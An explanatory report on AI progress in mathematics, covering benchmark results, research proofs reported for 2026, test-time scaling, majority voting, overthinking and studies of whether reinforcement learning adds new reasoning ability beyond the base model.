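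The last column is for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. The 17% is seven of 41 research-level problems. The test is hard because one proof may need thousands of lines of code and build on mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean.

At the IMO in July 2026, the Chinese company RedNote scored a perfect 42 with dots-note-3.0, which Chen describes as the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei also reported a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), in *Наздогнав людей*, says companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished. RedNote said it allowed no human intervention and sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking.

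### FrontierMath

FrontierMath goes well beyond olympiad mathematics, but it checks only final answers. The answers are hard to guess, such as very large numbers, so g in the earlier formula is small. A model can still reach the correct answer by relying on a pattern it has not proved.

Scores on the benchmark also depend on how the test is run. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. When Epoch AI tested the public version in April 2025, it solved about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more inference compute or better supporting software, and noted that OpenAI had tested o3 on 180 problems, while its own test used a different set of 290. The public model was also a different version from the one announced in December. Because the model version and the problems both differed, the 15-point gap does not measure the value of extra thinking.

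Even 10% was higher than the scores "indistinguishable from zero" that *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes for the same month. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the private problems of the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* describes its newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, as a set of meaningful unsolved research problems.

### Research mathematics in 2026

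In February 2026, AI was still struggling with research problems. In *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reported on a challenge that gave AI a week to solve ten problems set by experts. He concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

The results improved quickly after that. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The problem had been open for 80 years. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems.

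OpenAI began training another model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other open problems by 21 September. The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

The largest release came on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model and links to the papers and Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. The model fully solved 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal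 for new mathematics.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by finding one case where it fails.

One of the October results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that every real part is exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no real part is above 7/8. Mathematicians had never before excluded zeros from a whole strip of this region, however narrow.

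Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The October and November results both limit how far the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. The October bound is roughly x^(7/8), and the Riemann hypothesis lowers it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, ignoring slower-growing factors, the bound falls from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

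According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and says that Claude contributed a key idea near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which work on Lean and its main mathematics library, endorsed it the next day.

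There is still no version that people can read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages. A proof gives much better evidence than a bare answer, but a proof that only a computer can follow does little to explain why the result is true. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October papers could do many new things with them, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field.

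djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the overall pace by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. AI has therefore done more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

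### What this shows about extended inference

The October release offers some of the best evidence of what one model can do with a long time to think. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues say each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which they very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. That is about 100 to 2,000 times the 8,793 thinking tokens that R1 averaged on contest problems. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI used about eleven times the three-hour average for each result it published.

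Some of the most famous results do not fit this description. OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure for the zeta function result, and Leech and colleagues infer that the result needed far more compute. A mathematician also guided the model on the Riemann proof. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much help the model had with the rest.

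Proofs of this kind probably require a great deal of inference. Even at ten tokens per line, the Riemann proof would take 170 million tokens to write out, far more than any chat model writes in one reply. But long inference is not enough. OpenAI's experimental model already had hours to work on the IMO in July 2025, on problems that talented teenagers could solve. An hour of computation is not a fixed amount, since hardware differs, but thinking time alone is unlikely to explain the progress from there to the results of October 2026. The later model was new, and better training or a stronger base model may have contributed as much as the length of its reasoning.

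Testing a chat model on the same problems would help to separate these effects, but Petrov and colleagues did not do so. They mention an earlier study that graded full proofs by two older models, but neither was a reasoning model. FrontierMath's first evaluation, in November 2024, included both kinds of model. GPT-4o and o1-preview each solved less than 2% of the problems, so the test was too hard to show any difference between them.

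Epoch AI compared chat and reasoning models mostly on tests whose answers are easy to check, and it expects the benefit of reasoning to remain smaller where checking is harder. If it is right, reasoning may help less with an ordinary written proof than the 41-point gap between V3 and R1 on the AIME suggests.

Lean would allow a fairer comparison, because a program could check any number of attempts without a person picking out the correct one. With a budget of 1 to 20 million tokens per problem, a chat model writing 2,000 tokens at a time could make between 500 and 10,000 attempts. A reasoning model built on the same base could use the same budget for a few long attempts. If the chat model proved nearly as many theorems, most of the reasoning model's advantage would come from the amount of computation, not from how the model had learned to use it.

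## Does accuracy keep rising as a model writes more?

Accuracy usually rises as a reasoning model writes more, but the gains shrink, and on many problems accuracy eventually levels off or falls. Accuracy also depends on how the tokens are divided among attempts. A million tokens can cover a few very long attempts at a problem or thousands of short ones.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these two approaches sequential and parallel scaling in *s1*. In sequential scaling, the model writes a single long chain in which each step can build on everything before it, so the model can correct earlier mistakes. In parallel scaling, the model makes separate attempts that can run at the same time but can't build on one another. A vote or a checking program can then choose among the answers.

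### What a logarithmic curve means

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of AIME accuracy against inference compute, with the compute on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a rising straight line, which has the form

accuracy = a + b·log₂(C)

Here C is compute, a sets the height of the line, and b is the number of percentage points each doubling of compute adds.

If each doubling adds 5 points, raising accuracy from 40% to 60% takes four doublings, or 16 times the compute. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 5 points, but going from 16,000 to 17,000 adds only about 0.4. A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis means equal gains per doubling but quickly shrinking gains per token. The line must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

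A line like this could arise if every problem needs some minimum amount of reasoning. If some problems need about 1,000 tokens, an equal number need 2,000, and an equal number need 4,000, each doubling lets the model solve the same number of additional problems. Tokens beyond a problem's minimum, though, would not improve accuracy on that problem.

R1 writes more when a problem is harder. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it used fewer than 100 tokens to add 1 and 1 and an average of 8,793 on the 2024 contest problems. It solved 61.8% of those problems, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

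### When voting helps

GPT-4o could use as many tokens as R1 by answering each question many times and taking a vote. Whether this works depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The remaining 30% of its answers are all different from one another. With three votes, the right answer wins outright if it appears at least twice, which has a probability of

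3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If the right answer appears once and the other two answers differ from each other, the vote is a three-way tie. This happens 29.7% of the time, and a random choice picks the right answer in a third of those cases, which adds 9.9 percentage points. Total accuracy is 31.5%, slightly better than a single attempt.

More votes lower accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. With 64 votes, for example, the right answer might get about 19 on average and the common wrong answer about 26. If no two wrong answers ever match, each gets only one vote, so the right answer almost always wins.

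| Votes | Right answer wins, one wrong answer at 40% | Right answer wins, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 31.5% | 36.3% |
| 64 | About 17% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Nearly 100% |

With enough votes, the result is the model's most common answer. When a model solves a problem 30% of the time, voting will therefore almost always succeed if every wrong answer is less common than the right one, and almost always fail if some wrong answer is more common.

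On AIME 2024, majority voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while it raised R1's from 79.8% to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. At least one of R1's 64 attempts was correct on 27 problems, so voting chose a wrong answer on only one of them.

Voting among separate answers also did little for GPT-4o on the 2024 contest problems, even when those answers together used more tokens than R1. DeepSeek's explanation is that the answers cannot build on one another, so a model that does not backtrack keeps repeating its mistakes.

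The comparison between GPT-4o and R1 is imperfect because they have different base models. Muennighoff's team tested a closer pair. They fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt, compared with 26.7% for the chat model. Even with 64 votes, the chat model scored lower than s1-32B.

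R1's results show that long reasoning and voting also work together. This is useful because a single chain can grow only until it reaches the model's maximum length. When Muennighoff and colleagues allowed s1-32B up to 512 reasoning steps, its responses exceeded that limit on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and accuracy dropped sharply.

### Cutting chains short and forcing them to continue

The most direct way to test the effect of length is to control it, which Muennighoff's team did with a method they call budget forcing. Their software shortens the model's reasoning by inserting the marker that ends the thinking phase, so the model has to give its best answer so far. It lengthens the reasoning by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model continues.

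Blocking s1-32B's end marker to make it keep writing raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%. The score levelled off after six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The gain is two more problems out of 30. The team also compared words for prolonging the reasoning. With two forced continuations, the model scored 53.3% using "Wait", only one problem more than the 50.0% it scored using "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word.

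*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that most, and possibly all, of the rise in s1's curve comes from cutting chains short. If a model normally needs 6,000 tokens to finish a solution, stopping it at 2,000 will lower its accuracy. A chart of these results will slope upwards, but it doesn't show that the model would benefit from 12,000 tokens. Results were inconsistent for chains that continued past their natural end, with the score rising after the fourth "Wait" and falling after the fifth.

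Asking a model to write a certain amount works less well than forcing it to. Muennighoff and colleagues found that s1-32B could not reliably count its tokens, even after being trained to. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

How much a model gains from writing more may also depend on its length limit in training. *Budget Internalization* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a fixed token budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the benefit of going beyond it. Adding "Wait" made the trained model use more tokens without restoring that benefit. DeepSeek may have avoided some of this by doubling R1-Zero's maximum length late in training.

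### What R1 does with its tokens

R1's reasoning is visible, so researchers can see how it uses its tokens. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that its reasoning chains have a regular structure. R1 restates the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches a provisional answer, then reconsiders that answer, often several times, before settling on a final one. Chains differ in length between tasks mostly because of the number and length of these reconsiderations.

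When R1 reconsiders, it sometimes tries a new approach but often repeats its earlier reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues call this repetition rumination and measure it partly by counting repeated sequences of five words. R1 repeated itself more on harder problems.

One of their examples asks how many ways eight people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas must sit together. R1 correctly treated the three as a block. There are 5! = 120 ways to arrange the block and the other five people, and 3! = 6 ways to order the three friends, so the right answer is 720. R1 then tried fixing Pierre's seat and putting the other two on either side of him, which gave 240. This counts only the arrangements with Pierre in the middle, a third of the total. R1 kept returning to the two results, and by its twentieth reconsideration it had produced a third answer, 480.

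Continuing to reason after finding the right answer is called overthinking, and it is easiest to see on simple problems. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total. R1 quickly reached the correct answer, three, then rechecked several times what "half that much" referred to.

On GSM8K, the collection this question comes from, R1 averaged 1,388 thinking tokens when it had no tight limit. Marjanović's team stopped the reasoning at various points, made R1 answer, and found that they could cut the tokens nearly in half without substantially reducing accuracy.

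The same cuts can greatly reduce accuracy on harder problems. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, tested two prompting methods that demand brief reasoning. Both made gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fall sharply on problems where it would normally write more than 10,000 tokens.

Their own method gives the model a short hint drawn from earlier solutions to similar problems. They built a library of these hints from 93,000 problems and tested it on 10,000 others.

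| Model | Tokens without hint | Tokens with hint | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 1.8 Pro | 3,453 | 1,411 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,257 | 976 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 819 | 650 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

ByteDance's Doubao Seed model wrote 59% less with almost no loss of accuracy, apparently because much of its usual reasoning was a search for a method that a short hint could supply. The benefit was less reliable on 120 problems from recent contests, where Zhao and colleagues used a smaller library. Four of the five models they tested wrote less, but two of those became slightly less accurate.

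The table also shows that token count is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing different models. Without hints, gpt-oss-120b wrote only about 50% more than GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker chat model, but scored 34 points higher. Doubao Seed wrote almost three times as much as gpt-oss-120b and scored 1.4 points higher.

### Why long answers are more often wrong

R1's wrong answers on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GSM8K came after longer chains, on average, than its correct ones. Ballon and colleagues found a similar tendency in o3-mini. Problem difficulty alone can produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes.

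Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It writes 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and gets 95% of them right. It writes 12,000 tokens on each hard problem and gets 40% right. Its correct answers average about 5,000 tokens and its wrong answers about 11,200. The wrong answers are more than twice as long, although length has no effect on accuracy in this example.

Comparing many attempts at the same problem removes this distortion. Marjanović's team had R1 attempt each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems 50 times and sorted each problem's attempts into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. The average over all 30 problems followed the same pattern, and the team describes each problem as having a "sweet spot" in length.

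They found something similar when R1 multiplied large numbers. It always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve, however much it wrote. Between seven and eleven digits, accuracy rose as the chains got longer, then fell considerably in the longest ones.

Even with the problem held fixed, an attempt may be long because the model started with the wrong method and cannot find an answer that works. Marjanović and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the decline in accuracy. The extra reasoning would cause the error only under their other explanation, which is that R1 sometimes finds the correct answer, wrongly rejects it and ends up with a different one.

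In an experiment with s1-32B, the effect of a length limit on accuracy depended on how the researchers enforced it. Muennighoff's team sampled answers to AIME problems repeatedly until they got one below a chosen length, and accuracy rose as they lowered the limit. When they instead cut the model's reasoning off at a chosen length, lower limits reduced accuracy.

The two results are compatible because attempts that happen to be short are often the ones where the model found the right approach immediately, and cutting off a long attempt doesn't give it a better start. Selecting short attempts was also very inefficient, since the team needed an average of 655 tries to get one below 3,500 thinking tokens.

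To find out whether length itself does harm, researchers have to change it directly while keeping the problem the same. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The software can either vary how many times it adds "Wait" or keep adding it until every chain reaches the same number of tokens. Both tests are imperfect because an artificial "Wait" may prompt the model to doubt a correct answer it would otherwise have kept.

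Marjanović and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that more inference compute doesn't help. The best length for a hard problem may be one at which the model would already get an easy problem wrong. Their reasoning chains had at most 32,000 tokens, while OpenAI's research results of October 2026 probably took millions each, so the useful length depends on the model as well as the problem.

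### Equal budgets on mathematics tests

If a reasoning model and a chat model use the same number of tokens, the reasoning model's advantage can't come simply from writing more. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared two matched pairs this way, R1 with V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The chat versions could use their tokens to make more short attempts.

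On MATH-500, the chat versions did about as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. These results use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so the reasoning versions' practical advantage was probably larger than the results show.

Shojaee and colleagues could not tell whether the gap grew because harder problems need real reasoning or because the chat models had benefited more from seeing older problems in training. People scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, so the 2025 exam does not seem to have been harder for them.

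In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) compared a reasoning model with and without its thinking phase. They used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. To skip the thinking phase, they filled it in advance with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to writing out a solution.

At about 700 tokens per answer on AMC 2023, an American contest, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking phase and 28.9% with it. This is not very surprising, since 700 tokens would cut off most long chains of reasoning well before they reached an answer. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with thinking on single attempts.

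Ma's team also let the model vote among several answers, with the same limit on the length of each.

| Test | Token limit per answer | Vote with thinking | Vote without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

The differences on the AIME are only one problem each. DeepSeek reported that the same model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 in single attempts when it could write up to 32,768 tokens. Voting among short answers scored far lower, with or without a thinking phase. Skipping the thinking phase works well when tokens or time are limited, but it doesn't replace long reasoning on hard contest problems.

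The results were more favourable to skipping the thinking phase on two collections of formal theorems, where the Lean program checked every proof. With no token limit, the model proved about as many theorems without the thinking phase as with it, and used less than a third of the tokens. Either way, it proved far more theorems than Qwen's chat model of the same size.

Most of the advantage on these theorems seems to come from the training, since it remained when the long chain was removed. Ma and colleagues do not know why theorem proving differs from the AIME in this respect. The difference isn't because the theorems are easy, since the paper reports that o1 proved only 30% of the theorems in one collection.

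### Puzzles and the dispute over collapse

Because contest problems vary in too many ways at once, Shojaee's team at Apple also used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

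At equal token budgets, the chat versions matched or beat the reasoning versions on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed completely on the hardest ones.

On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early in its reasoning chain and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, correct solutions tended to come late, after several failures, and on hard puzzles they didn't appear at all.

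The most disputed finding was that accuracy collapsed on hard puzzles. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but close to the point of failure they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning. Giving the models a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. In another puzzle, people cross a river in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Some of Apple's versions were impossible because they had six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but Apple still gave the models a zero for failing to solve them.

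Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching the limit on answer length, or shortening long lists of moves to save space. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

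The length limit cannot explain the whole collapse. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, and listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version, Shojaee's team removed the impossible river puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped early to save space would not make a wrong move so soon.

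In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which supports Apple's view that length was not the only problem.

On the river puzzle, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved versions with up to 100 pairs of people when the boat held four. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, even though the models Apple tested had mostly failed with three pairs and a boat that size. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think these are difficult because so few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and at least part of the collapse was specific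 to the models Apple tested.

Performance on the tower puzzle is also weak evidence about most mathematics. Once somebody knows the method, solving the puzzle is a long mechanical task that a program can do instantly. Contest problems rarely need hundreds of perfect moves in a row, and finding the method is usually the hard part. The result at medium difficulty is more relevant here, because reasoning models did better with the same number of tokens.

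### Do backtracking and checking lead to correct answers?

The habits that make reasoning models look careful are not always the ones that go with correct answers. Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 responses from small reasoning and chat models. For each behaviour, they calculated what they call its lift:

lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

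A lift of +10 points means that responses with the behaviour are correct 10 points more often than responses without it.

The table shows four of the behaviours. "Matching confidence" means that the certainty a response expresses fits the strength of its reasoning. The frequencies for this behaviour are for MATH-500 only, while the others are ranges over six tests, some of which include images. The overall lift covers the text-only models. The last column compares eight responses from one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, to each of 250 MATH-500 problems.

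| Behaviour | Frequency in reasoning models | Frequency in chat models | Overall lift | Lift on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Matching confidence | 66% | 68% | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed doubt far more often than chat models. But these behaviours had much lower overall lifts than matching confidence, which was about equally common in both kinds of model. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training does not especially strengthen the behaviours that best predict success.

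The same-question results weaken this conclusion somewhat. Expressing doubt no longer predicts wrong answers, which suggests its negative overall lift came mainly from harder questions. Self-correction predicts correct answers almost as well as matching confidence does. This also holds in the same-question comparison for vision-language reasoning, which involves images as well as text, where self-correction has a lift of +15.3 points and matching confidence +18.6. Reasoning training may therefore have strengthened at least one useful habit, although all the models in the study were small.

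The figures for matching confidence may also be too high. GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it labelled each response, so it may have been more likely to label a confident response overconfident when the answer was wrong. Part of the link between the labels and correctness would then come from the labelling itself.

None of these figures shows that a behaviour causes correct answers. A model corrects itself only after writing something it then rejects, so self-correction partly reflects earlier mistakes.

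## Does the training add new ability or make existing solutions likelier?

Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the model already writes, so it may make occasional successes more common without adding new ability. Experiments on small models mostly support this view when the test problems resemble ones the base model has already learned to solve. The experiments also show some gains beyond the base model's ability, mainly when the training problems are slightly too hard for it.

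### How a base model can overtake its trained version

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Most of the trained versions came from an open project that had trained the base models directly with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH.

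The six tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench and Minerva, which contains many physics problems. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at every problem. To estimate which problems each model could solve given enough attempts, Yue's team calculated pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right.

The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two stronger trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but eventually fell behind as well.

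A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 50% of its attempts and problem B on 1%. The trained model solves A on 95% of its attempts and never solves B. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The test score is the average over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
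|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 38.5% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The base model moves ahead at the fifth attempt. Almost all of its later gain comes from B, which it has about a 92% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

Real models show a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after GRPO training on MATH problems.

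| Attempts (k) | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, after GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 20.9 | 22.6 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| 64 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

The base model overtakes the trained model between 4 and 8 attempts on MATH-500, and between 8 and 16 on the AIME. Its final lead on the AIME is only two problems out of 30.

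Yue's team also found that, after training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had low rates such as 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

In a separate experiment with GRPO, extending training from 150 to 450 steps raised pass@1 on new problems from 25.1% to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 from 68.3% to 63.9%, further below the base model's 69.1%. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's helped only slightly, so a loss of randomness cannot fully explain the gap.

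The result has exceptions. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, scoring between 96.4% and 97.4% against the base model's 96.2%. GRPO's small lead disappeared when training continued.

### Sound solutions and lucky answers

Pass@k can give credit for guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A language model's guesses are better than random, because the problem often rules out most answers.

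Yue's team took two precautions. They first asked the base model to answer AIME 2024 problems without any working, and removed those it occasionally got right. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18 problems. The researchers then read the solutions to the problems each model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts.

| Test | Model | Rarely solved problems | With at least one sound solution |
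|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | Trained | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024 | Base | 7 | 5, plus one unclear case |
| AIME 2024 | Trained | 6 | 4 |

By this count, the base model's rare successes were about as sound as the trained model's. But the AIME sample is tiny, and solutions are hard to judge by eye. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805. Both totals are 100 too low, so the difference between them is still 1,119, and the model reaches the right answer, 73.

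In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such cases distort the comparison. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct.

Wen's team applied CoT-Pass@K to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards uninformative groups. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, as Yue's team had found, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

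The base and trained models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the training problems all had whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics and answers in many forms.

A small reasoning model from DeepSeek judged the reasoning, because there were far too many chains for people to read. It checked each chain several times, and the researchers reviewed some of its hardest decisions by hand. If it sometimes approved flawed reasoning, that would mostly help the base model, which writes more of it, so such errors cannot easily explain the gap. If it tended to reject sound but untidy solutions, that could explain the gap, since base models often write untidily.

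Wen and colleagues also calculate how strongly a reward for correct answers favours sound reasoning. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. With a large group of attempts, the average advantage under GRPO is

sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −s(α − β) / σ

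where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If s is 30%, α is 90% and β is 20%, the average advantages are about +1.00 and −0.43, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument fails if β is as high as α, which can happen when a bad habit reliably produces the right answer on the training problems. Even when it holds, flawed reasoning can persist. In the team's own training run, the model came to answer most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

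### Would the base model have written the same solutions?

Yue's team also tested whether the trained model's solutions would look unusual to the base model. They used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text y of T tokens written in response to a problem x:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty, and 2 when it gives each token a probability of one half, on average. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model.

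The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The test covered two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Perplexity is also an average, so it can be low even when the base model is unlikely to produce one crucial step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a thousand, it would take that step only once in a thousand attempts, but the token raises the solution's perplexity by only about 0.7% compared with a token with probability 1.

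### Gains hidden by losses

Training can add new ability even when pass@256 falls, because a model may learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that their base model had failed on all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, mostly early on, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve, so the total fell.

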